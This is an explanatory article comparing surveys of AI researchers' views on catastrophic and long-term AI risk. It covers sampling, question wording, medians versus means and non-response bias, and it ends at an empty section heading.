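# What AI researchers work on and what they think about long-term risk

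## How to find out what a research field thinks and does

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked researchers how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and lasting loss of human power, and the median answer was 5%. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) asked AI researchers to name their biggest worry, and only about 3% named catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI.

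AI research is the work of building and studying computer systems that recognise images, write text, plan actions and do other things that used to need a person. Since 2016 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed people who do this work about where it is heading. Katja Grace leads the series, called the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), and the 5% comes from its 2023 round. The 3% comes from a survey that a team at University College London (UCL) ran in the summer of 2024. Neither number is a mistake, but the two teams contacted different people and asked them different questions, so interpreting the gap requires knowing how each number was produced.

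### Who counts as an AI researcher

Nobody keeps a register of AI researchers, so every survey team has to choose a list of names to represent the field. Grace and colleagues chose people who had published at selective venues. They looked for the email address of everyone who had published in 2022 at one of five big AI conferences or in one leading journal, and found about 20,000. O'Donovan and colleagues used a broader list. They started from preprints, which are papers posted online without waiting for peer review, collected 165,226 names from four AI-related categories of the preprint site arXiv, and invited 99,516 of these people at random. Their list includes company researchers, among whom preprints are popular, but also scientists from other fields who applied an AI tool and social scientists who study the technology. Three quarters of respondents said their job mostly involved AI,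 while 32 people said it did not involve AI at all.

A survey can also draw its sample from a learned society's membership list. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who have at least chosen to identify with the field but may not have published recently. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) used a stricter definition for natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. To qualify, a person needed two papers in three years at the venues of the main NLP association. Such a rule makes it possible to work out how many people qualify (6,323 in this case) and therefore how many did not respond.

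Company staff are harder to reach through a list, and outsiders often learn their opinions from individuals. Samuel Marks, for example, works at the AI company Anthropic on ways for people to supervise AI systems whose output they cannot easily check. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports Marks as saying that AI developers are generally more concerned about extinction the more senior they are, though this is one insider's impression of colleagues. The non-profit Palisade Research has published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but it found them through its own contacts and admits that safety teams were overrepresented, according to SMARTmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

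The choice of list matters most when it decides how many safety specialists get in, meaning people whose research aims to prevent AI systems from causing harm. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, put nine statements to 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning, who marked their agreement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One statement was that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. Safety researchers averaged 1.57 on it, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. A sample of half safety researchers and half academics would therefore average 2.42 and seem to reject the statement, while academics alone lean slightly towards accepting it. (Field had only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme, so the size of the gap is rough.)

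Swapping one selective conference for another seems to change the results much less. ESPAI went to authors from two venues in 2022 and six in 2023, and where Grace and colleagues checked, the opinions of authors from the original two were very similar to those of the full 2023 sample.

### Three kinds of question

ESPAI's main probability question was about the chance of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Someone who answers 5% thinks there is a one in twenty chance of this happening, which is high for an outcome this bad. But the answer doesn't show how they rank this danger against others, or whether they had a number in mind before being asked.

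Other surveys ask respondents whether they agree with a statement. One of Field's statements was "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", and 77% agreed. But a person who puts the risk at 1% and a person who puts it at 50% can both agree with that. In the same survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. Since 77 and 43 add up to 120, at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because a risk can deserve attention and still be exaggerated, but the overlap shows how little we can learn from a single percentage of this kind. The answer scale also affects the results. Field offered a neutral middle option, while Michael and colleagues deliberately left it out so that respondents with even a slight leaning had to choose a side.

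An open question lets respondents write what they like. The UCL item was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which has the advantage of not suggesting extinction to respondents. But because it asks for only one thing, someone who puts extinction at 5% and thinks a flood of misinformation is nearly certain can reasonably write "misinformation" and not be counted in the 3%. Sorting the answers also takes judgement. O'Donovan and colleagues coded 3,718 replies into 51 categories. The 3% is their category "existential risk", the fear that advanced AI could do catastrophic or irreversible harm. They separately counted "alignment and control", the worry that AI will not follow human values or submit to human control, and "disempowerment", the loss of human agency or meaning through automation. With so many categories, most shares are small. The largest, malicious use, was 10.6%.

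So the same researcher could answer 5% to Grace and colleagues' question, agree with Field's statement and write "misinformation" in response to O'Donovan and colleagues, without changing their mind.

### Medians, means and people who do not answer

To get the mean of a set of answers, add them up and divide by how many there are. To get the median, line them up from lowest to highest and take the middle one, or the point halfway between the middle two. Here are two invented groups of ten researchers, each of whom has estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe:

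| Ten invented answers (%) | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 6, 8, 10, 12 | 5 | 5 |
| 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 6, 8, 50, 80 | 5 | 15.8 |

The two rows differ only in their last two answers. The median does not change because the fifth and sixth answers are the same in both rows. The mean more than triples, to a figure that nobody gave and that is well above eight of the ten answers.

The real ESPAI answers from 2023 resemble the lower row, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. SMARTmania reported that the next round, from December 2024, produced a median of 10% and a mean of 18% from 1,489 answers. Journalists sometimes confuse the two measures. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* called the 5% the "mean prediction", though the actual mean was about three times as high. The median is the better guide to what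 a typical researcher thinks, but it doesn't show how alarmed the most alarmed researchers are. A reader who cares about that needs the mean or, better, the whole spread of answers.

A survey's response rate is the share of eligible people invited who take part. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) publishes standard formulas for it, but figures for the same survey can still differ. The UCL team invited 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 began the survey, 5,318 finished it, and 4,260 were included in the analysis. O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the number who began. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of ESPAI's methods that Grace wrote, gives 4%, which matches the number in the analysis. ESPAI's own response rate in 2023 was 15%.

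What makes a low rate worrying is non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer differ in opinion from people who do not. For a mean, its size follows from simple arithmetic:

bias = (1 − response rate) × (mean of those who answered − mean of those who did not)

Suppose 15 out of 100 researchers answer a survey, and their estimates average 16%. If the other 85 would also have averaged 16%, the low response rate causes no bias. If they would have averaged 6%, the true mean for all 100 is 7.5%, and the survey overestimates it by 8.5 points. A low response rate biases the average only if the two groups' averages differ, and for a given difference, the bias grows as the response rate falls.

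The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) warns that high non-response undermines the reason for treating respondents as a random selection from the population. However, AAPOR's *Response Rates* (2022) notes that some of the least biased results have come from surveys with less than optimal response rates, and advises readers to look for other signs of quality. One such sign is whether respondents resemble the field in ways that can be checked. In Michael and colleagues' survey, 58% of respondents were in the United States and 3% in China, compared with 35% and 9% of the NLP association's members. This imbalance could distort the results on questions where researchers in the two countries think differently.

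### What researchers say and what they do

Surveys record stated priorities, which are what people say matters. In ESPAI, 70% said that society should give AI safety research a higher priority than it has now, but respondents could say so without giving anything up. Revealed priorities show in behaviour, such as the papers researchers write, the money funders spend and the staff employers hire.

Much of that behaviour consists of incremental work, research that improves an existing method or application by a limited step without aiming at general intelligence. Driver assistance is an example. These systems use cameras, and often radar, to locate lane markings, other vehicles and pedestrians. If the car drifts over a line, the system steers it gently back. If somebody steps into the road and the driver does not react, the system brakes. The driver remains in charge and must keep watching.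 A researcher in this area might spend a year getting the software to spot pedestrians slightly more reliably on a wet night. The resulting paper would probably go under computer vision, one of the four preprint categories from which the UCL team drew its names.

We can't infer from that year of work that the researcher thinks little of long-term risk, because people pick topics according to their training, the jobs on offer and what reviewers will accept. Michael and colleagues point out that a junior researcher may avoid a topic they consider important because they believe the community does not value it. Researchers may also consider a problem grave without thinking it is worth working on now. Grace and colleagues asked their respondents about the alignment problem, which is that an advanced AI system may do exactly what people ask for instead of what they want. About 54% called it a very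 important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

What researchers work on is also an imperfect guide to what they believe, because they don't choose it entirely themselves. An employee's research topic reflects the employer's budget, and most respondents in the UCL survey thought the technology industry had too big a role in setting research priorities. Counts of published papers also miss the research that companies don't publish.

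### Near-term and long-term concerns

Writers on AI commonly sort worries into near-term ones, such as biased algorithms, loss of privacy or accidents with self-driving cars, and long-term ones, which usually involve artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, object that this sorting merges four separate questions:

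- Capabilities: does the worry concern today's systems or much more advanced ones?
- Impacts: does it concern effects on society now or far in the future?
- Certainty: do people understand the problem fairly well, or is it speculative?
- Extremity: does it matter at any scale, or chiefly because the harm could be enormous?

Each of these is a matter of degree, and a worry can be "near" on one and "far" on another. For example, unfair algorithms already in use might entrench inequality for generations, which would be a distant impact from a present capability. People tend to overlook such cases when they think in terms of two camps.

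The merging also leads people to cite surveys on questions the surveys cannot settle. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni used survey data on when experts expected superhuman AI to argue against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who held that such AI could threaten humanity's existence. As Prunkl and Whittlestone recount, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not assume that superhuman AI was close. Etzioni's data on timing therefore did not address whether such AI would be dangerous.

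The shorthand is useful because the four questions are related to some extent. As Prunkl and Whittlestone grant, a person who cares most about the largest possible harms will often have to accept speculative ones. But the part about timing is now outdated. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers, and 30.4% found it very plausible that an AI system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, according to a Romanian report, Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The group was small and loosely defined, but nearly a third of it considered a standard long-term worry very plausible in the near term. It is better to define "long-term risk" by capability than by date, as possible large-scale harm from AI systems much more capable than those in use when somebody asks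 the question, however soon such systems arrive.

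## The view that most researchers have everyday concerns and a few voices dominate

One way to reconcile the 5% and 3% figures is to treat the 3% as the better guide to what researchers care about. On this view, most AI researchers worry about current uses of AI, such as spreading false stories or replacing workers, and the public hears about extinction mainly because a few famous or powerful people keep talking about it. The UCL team wrote, as quoted by Tech Brew (2025), that researchers hold a wide range of views, which are "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people".

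A survey of researchers can test whether most of them have everyday concerns, but it can't do much to test whether a few voices dominate, because that depends on whom journalists and politicians listen to.

### The argument in 2015

In 2015 Bill Gates joined Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking in warning publicly about superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than people. *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (Popular Science, 2015) contrasted their warnings with the opinions of people who built AI systems. The magazine's reporter had chosen these researchers for their experience with machine learning, in which software learns from examples, not for anything they had said about superintelligence. The start-up Vicarious, in which Musk had invested to keep an eye on the field, was doing nothing to guard against superintelligence. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's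 director of AI research, stressed that intelligence and autonomy are different, and thought Musk had exaggerated when he compared AI to nuclear weapons. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal was more careful and left open what might happen in the distant future. The reporter concluded that researchers considered superintelligence a low priority and asked why anyone should trust Gates over them.

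A few hand-picked researchers can't show what a whole field thought. But the article already relied on the idea, still central to this view, that the people who build AI know best what it can do, while the loudest warnings come from people who don't build it.

Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google before becoming chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known version of the argument. In an interview in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he saw no realistic path from the systems he was working on to the dangers that Musk and Hawking described, and compared the problem to overpopulation on Mars. The forum post *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* reproduces the remark at length. Ng imagined a Martian colony, centuries from now, where people are dying of pollution and somebody asks how he can fail to care. He answered that "it's just not productive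 to work on that right now". Ng accepted that the danger might one day be real, perhaps in hundreds or thousands of years, but thought nobody could usefully work on it yet.

He also thought the subject distracted people from the more pressing problem of job losses. At a San Francisco conference, he repeated the comparison with Mars and said robots would instead take people's jobs, as Higginbotham reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (2016). A year later, he complained that hype about evil AI was whitewashing this more serious problem, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017).

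The argument about Mars depends heavily on how soon dangerous systems might arrive. If they are centuries away, early work on them is probably wasted, but if they are 20 years away, it may not be, even by Ng's standard of what is productive. The argument about distraction doesn't depend on dates in the same way, and it has lasted better. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a later editorial in *Nature*, argues that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for AI, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It adds that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

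In 2015 the loudest voices were celebrities from outside AI research, but the later *Nature* editorial was partly about people who run AI companies. Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* quotes Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who also sits on an OpenAI advisory council on risk. He says such scenarios are science fiction and tempt the companies because they help with recruitment. That may be true of some executives, but it doesn't explain well why Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic. According to the same article, he left because he thought the company and its competitors were developing AI irresponsibly. A warning can also be correct even if a company profits from it.

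### Etzioni's poll of AAAI fellows

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, wanted numbers instead of anecdotes, and he used data from his own survey to argue against Nick Bostrom. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent the anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, who are recognized for major contributions to the field, usually over at least ten years. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, its only question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows replied, a response rate of 41%.

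| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". According to the subtitle of his article, few of the people who should know "believe AI is a threat to humanity".

In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Dafoe, a political scientist, and Russell, a computer scientist, objected that a question about timing cannot measure concern. The objection was partly personal, because Russell was one of the fellows who had answered "more than 25 years", and Etzioni had in effect counted him among the unworried although he was worried about superintelligence. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that people worry about climate change even though its worst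 effects may be decades off. They also noted that Etzioni could have used the same answers for the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. Bostrom, by contrast, had asked highly cited AI researchers about harm, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly for humanity.

In his published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting a fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He stood by the value of his data but did not explain how a predicted date could measure concern. Dafoe and Russell clearly have the stronger argument. The poll does support a weaker form of Ng's premise, since 74 of the 80 fellows thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away or would never come. But "more than 25 years" could mean 30, far less than the centuries Ng had in mind.

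### The UCL survey

O'Donovan and colleagues avoided Etzioni's mistake by asking researchers directly what worried them. Their survey is the best evidence for this view, and it is much larger than any survey the view's supporters had in 2016.

The team took researchers' names from arXiv papers dated January 2020 to February 2024. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and people who had not answered got two reminders but no payment. The low response rate is a problem, but O'Donovan and colleagues analysed 4,260 responses from people working in 92 countries, a quarter of whom worked in the United States. About 77% worked at universities or research organisations, and 71% had doctorates. The questionnaire was only in English, which probably kept out some researchers, and only 8% of those who named a country worked in China.

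The team first tried sorting the 3,718 answers to the open question with software that groups texts by topic, but found the results unhelpful and sorted the answers by hand. One researcher read a tenth of them and drew up 65 categories, which the team discussed and reduced to 51 before coding the rest. Each answer could go into up to three categories. Ananya Karanam did most of this work. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam accepts that the team's own judgement shaped the categories, but thinks people who knew the debates could spot distinctions that software would miss.

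Malicious use came first, at 10.6%. The coders used this category for deliberate harm and put careless or inappropriate use under "misuse", which came to 9.9%. Misinformation followed at 8.8% and the effect on jobs at 7.1%. Existential risk came sixteenth at 3.4%, or about 126 people, while roughly 190 (5.1%) gave hype about AI as their main worry. One researcher in the malicious-use category said they were not worried about a superintelligent machine going rogue, only about how people use much "stupider" AI for their own benefit.

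This is fairly strong evidence that most researchers in 2024 did not think of extinction first. The large number of academics in the sample doesn't seem to explain the result, since Karanam found about the same share, 3%, among researchers in industry.

### Adding up the long-term worries

The 3.4% is nonetheless too narrow a measure of concern about long-term risk, because the coders put several closely related fears into other categories:

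| Category | What the coders put in it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | Whether AI follows human values and stays under human control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | Superintelligent or sentient systems | 2.0% |
| Safety | Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | Loss of human agency or meaning through automation | 1.0% |
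| Sum | | 12.0% |

The share for these categories combined is at most 12%, because someone who wrote about both losing control of AI and extinction could be counted twice. It is at least 4%, the size of the largest category. For comparison, malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use add up to 26.8%, but O'Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of them. If the long-term categories overlap to the same degree, the true share is about 11%. It may well be lower, since fears of extinction and of losing control often go together.

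The table's categories separate everyday worries from catastrophic ones less clearly than their names suggest. One answer under "advanced AI" was "I think the most interesting one is AGI", which expresses interest more than fear. Other categories may include catastrophic worries. Karanam noticed that few of the people who wrote about misuse described what they had in mind, so some may have meant students cheating and others terrorists designing a virus. According to Gulf News, many AI researchers think the danger lies in people using AI to wipe out their adversaries, and that fear could easily have been counted under "malicious use".

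No more than 11% of researchers named any single worry. The question asked for only one, so these small shares don't show that everyone else was unconcerned. But at least twice as many researchers named some ordinary way of using AI badly as named anything in the long-term categories.

Karanam also thinks that talk of existential risk, alignment and control has spread from a Silicon Valley niche into the wider field, which fits less well with the idea that a few voices dominate. Her evidence is that 3% of researchers in both universities and companies wrote about existential risk, and more wrote about alignment and control. These remain minority concerns in the field, but celebrities and executives are no longer the only people who raise them.

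### Researchers and the UK public

The UCL team also reused questions from surveys of the British public. In their survey, 87% of researchers said that AI's benefits outweigh its risks or that the two are in balance, and 9% said that the risks outweigh the benefits. When the Office for National Statistics asked people in the UK in 2023, the figures were 57% and 28%. Among the public, 36% did not believe AI would have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers.

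The public and researchers agreed more about harms. Both groups chose the same top three from a list of possible negative effects: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was reduced contact between people.

O'Donovan and colleagues warn against reading these comparisons too precisely, because their own respondents came from all over the world. However, they found no substantial difference in how UK researchers answered on the main issues. The surveys were also about a year apart, while AI was changing quickly.

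Researchers' optimism about AI is weak evidence of whether they fear a catastrophe. People who think extinction talk misrepresents the field may quote the 87% figure, but it includes everyone who thinks the risks are as large as the benefits. A person can also think that AI will probably do a great deal of good and still see a small chance of disaster. O'Donovan and colleagues describe another survey, of 2,352 AI scientists, in which the largest group (40.9%) saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with only 21.2% of the public.

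The UCL team suggests why public debate might nevertheless sound more extreme than the researchers do. Sociologists of technology have argued that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than those one step removed, who don't see the failed experiments and unresolved doubts. If this is true of AI, confident predictions of paradise or extinction should come more often from executives and commentators than from working researchers. The idea is plausible, but the survey supports it only indirectly. The range of worries it found shows that researchers disagree with one another, but each may still be quite sure of their own opinion.

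### AI as "normal technology"

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as a potential superintelligence. They took the phrase from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also apply it to technologies that transformed society, such as electricity and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor describe current AI as a tool, not something like a separate species. They predict that AI will remain a normal technology for the foreseeable future and advise treating it as one.

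Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest economic and social changes to take decades, even if AI methods improve quickly. After somebody invents a method, such as the large language model, companies build products with it, people and organisations decide whether to adopt these products, and the technology eventually spreads through the economy. Each step takes time because firms have to reorganise their work and regulators have to approve new uses. Narayanan and Kapoor advise keeping AI under human control, which they think requires neither drastic policies nor a technical breakthrough.

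Some readers took this to mean that AI is nothing to worry about. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that powerful technologies often have unforeseen social effects, which makes AI a harder problem for governments. Their central claim is that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so society has many opportunities to intervene.

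In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that criminals don't wait for slow institutions, and they make a separate argument about misuse. They say the outcome depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. Software that finds security holes faster than any person has been freely available for years, and defenders have used it to repair their systems. Kapoor and Narayanan favour resilience, which means making society better at withstanding and recovering from harm, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA more carefully. They prefer this to restricting who may have powerful AI, because rivals can catch up with the leading systems within months.

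The AI Futures Project, whose members expect much faster change, disputes most of this. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group denies that advanced AI will spread slowly and that human control is enough if AI systems don't share human aims. It also objects to labelling some risks "speculative" and giving them low priority. That objection also applies to the UCL team, which calls existential risk speculative and wants policymakers to concentrate on harms that already concern the public. The disagreement is largely about whether people would keep control of systems much more capable than today's. The many opportunities to intervene are a real safeguard if people keep control, but might disappear when they were most needed if people lose it.

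The UCL answers fit the label's description of AI as a tool, since many respondents worried about what people would do with it. It is much less clear whether researchers accept the prediction, as about half of them agreed that AGI is inevitable (the survey left the term undefined). Nobody asked them about the label itself, because Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay nine months after the survey closed.

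Its authors have since changed the emphasis of their position. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but maintain that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They criticise people who believe that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, among whom they count many AI chief executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics. They also criticise people who want to preserve existing institutions as they are. They want to reform institutions and make resilience central to managing AI's risks, with alignment as one defence among several. They also plan regular tests of whether AI can automate AI research, because they take the possibility seriously enough to want early warning of it. Ng's comparison with Mars, by contrast, implied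 that nobody needed to look yet. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had produced.

Researchers' views may have changed too. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Its question and respondents differed from UCL's, so it can't show how many researchers have changed their minds since 2024. But a researcher who wants to stop frontier AI does not accept the advice that goes with calling AI normal, whatever they would name as their biggest worry.

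## The view that concern about catastrophe is common among researchers

People who think the field is worried start from ESPAI's median estimate of extinction risk, which seems to have risen from 5% in October 2023 to 10% in December 2024, according to SMARTmania's figure for the later round. Differences in wording may explain part of the rise, because AI Impacts asked about extinction in several ways in 2023 and one version already had a median of 10%. Grace and colleagues have described the 2023 round in much more detail, so it is still the best guide to who gives such answers.

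Supporters of this view claim that ordinary researchers, who take no part in campaigns about AI, think the chance of a catastrophe is too large to ignore. This could be true even if most researchers don't expect a catastrophe or consider it their main worry.

### Scott Alexander's list

In 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander wrote Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* in reply to the *Popular Science* article and similar pieces. He complained that journalists kept quoting the same few sceptics, such as Ng and LeCun, without mentioning that other researchers disagreed. So he made a list of his own. To get on it, a person had to be a highly cited professor or a respected scientist in industry, work in AI, and have made several strong statements about extreme risk from superintelligence or about a "singularity" in the near future. (The singularity is a point at which AI starts to improve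 itself and leaves human intelligence behind.)

The twelve people who qualified included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook; Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind; and Richard Sutton, a leading figure in reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. Two others, Alan Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good, were long-dead pioneers of computing.

Believing in the singularity was enough to be included on the list, so not everyone on it was worried. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, expected machines to surpass people by 2050 and welcomed them as humanity's heirs. The list refutes the claim that no serious AI researcher took the danger seriously, but its names were hand-picked, just as the magazine's sceptics were.

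Alexander also argued that the two camps hardly disagreed. LeCun, when asked to clarify his position, said people should plan precautions even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, another supposed sceptic, thought that even a small chance of disaster justified some work in advance. According to Alexander, the dispute was about when to start preparing, which depended on whether AI might improve too suddenly for people to react. If he was right, a survey should find many researchers who expect AI to turn out well but still see some chance of disaster.

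### The Müller and Bostrom poll

Alexander had one poll to draw on. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a questionnaire that they sent to four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked people to assume that machines would one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". These are the average probabilities for the two worst outcomes:

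| Group | Answered | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 17% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 12% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 13% | 6% |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 13% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 13% | 18% |

The last row adds up to 31%, which is why Müller and Bostrom wrote that experts saw about a one in three chance of a bad or extremely bad result. The 31% is the average of the probabilities the experts gave, not the share of experts who expected a bad result.

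The overall figure also depends heavily on who took part. More than two thirds of the respondents had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom helped to run, and the AGI conferences attracted people who wanted the field to return to building general intelligence. People who thought the subject was misguided had less reason to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused to answer and called the questionnaire biased.

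The answers from the most cited authors are better evidence, though the sample was only 29 people. These researchers were about as unlikely to be campaigners as any in AI, since most did technical work and had probably never heard of Müller or Bostrom. On average, they put the probability of existential catastrophe at 8%.

This concern also predates the campaigns. Müller and Bostrom mention a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that the AI pioneer Donald Michie reported in 1973. Of those who answered a question about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half considered it negligible, most of the others substantial, and a few overwhelming.

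### ESPAI in 2016 and 2022

For its first survey, AI Impacts adapted the question about long-run effects and sent it to a less selective group, people who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine learning conferences, regardless of their views on general intelligence. Respondents had to imagine more capable machines than in the original question, ones that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts also changed the example of an extremely bad outcome to human extinction.

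AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) found that researchers gave a catastrophic outcome a median probability of 5%. Grace, who wrote up the results, said it had been hard to tell whether the worried researchers people heard from were a loud minority or "the vocal tip of an opinion iceberg". She thought the answers supported the latter, but added that the 5% might partly reflect how badly people handle small probabilities.

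In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed authors at the same two conferences and got a lower figure. They invited 2,652 authors, and 524 took part. Grace and colleagues report that the respondents' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2%.

For the second ESPAI round, in the summer of 2022, AI Impacts invited a random half of the people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and 738 answered. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was again 5%, while the median for an extremely good one fell from 20% to 10%. AI Impacts also asked some respondents directly about extinction for the first time. Answers to the main version of this question had a median of 5% and a mean of 15.7%, but only 149 people answered it.

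### The 2023 round

The 2023 round gave stronger evidence for these results, with 2,778 respondents, of whom 1,321 answered the main extinction question. Grace and colleagues described the survey only vaguely in their invitations to reduce the chance that worried researchers would be keener to take part. They also offered everyone $50, after a trial in which payment raised the response rate.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the three versions of the extinction question, of which each respondent saw only one. Each version began "What probability do you put on", named a cause, and continued "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The third also had a time limit.

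| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "future AI advances", ending "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Respondents also answered the older question about the long-run effects of machines that outperform people at everything. They gave an extremely bad outcome a median probability of 5% and a mean of 9%, and 38% of them gave it at least a 10% chance. Across all four questions, the share who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%.

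The second version should not have had the highest median, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction and so can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. The second version also had the highest median in 2022, which suggests that its wording pushed answers up. Some AI researchers have criticised the framing of the questions and the survey's funding links, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The 5% from the main version is safer to quote than the 10% from the second.

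The 5% median does not seem to come from one group of researchers. Academics and industry researchers had the same median on the extinction questions. People who took their first degree in Asia had a higher median, 10%, than people who studied in North America or Europe, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the concern is found mainly in Silicon Valley.

Senior researchers gave similar answers. On the question about long-run effects, 57.8% of all respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. AI Impacts found almost the same share, 56.3%, among people whose work had more than 10,000 citations, and a lower share, 48%, among people who had spent at least 20 years in their current field.

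Researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 9% chance of extinction, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about them. Supporters of this view might say that people worry more as they learn more. Grace and colleagues point out that people may also think more about the subject because they already worry about it.

### Optimists who see a serious risk

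In 2023, 68.3% of these researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, yet 48% of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, at least a 5% chance. About a third of all respondents were therefore optimists who put the risk that high, and they made up more than half of everyone who did.

Alexander's argument predicts this pattern, which is another reason not to take the UCL respondents' optimism as a sign that they don't fear a catastrophe.

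Other answers suggest that the field is less worried. When Grace and colleagues asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, 55% of respondents said to a large extent or almost entirely. Some of them must have been thinking of cruder fears than their own, such as robots turning evil. In a 2022 survey of language researchers by Michael and colleagues, only 36% agreed that decisions by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

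The 36% and 57.8% results may conflict less than they appear to, because some people who give an event a 5% chance would not call it "plausible". Still, between a third and a little over half of researchers count as concerned, depending on whether the question asks for a probability.

### Misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality

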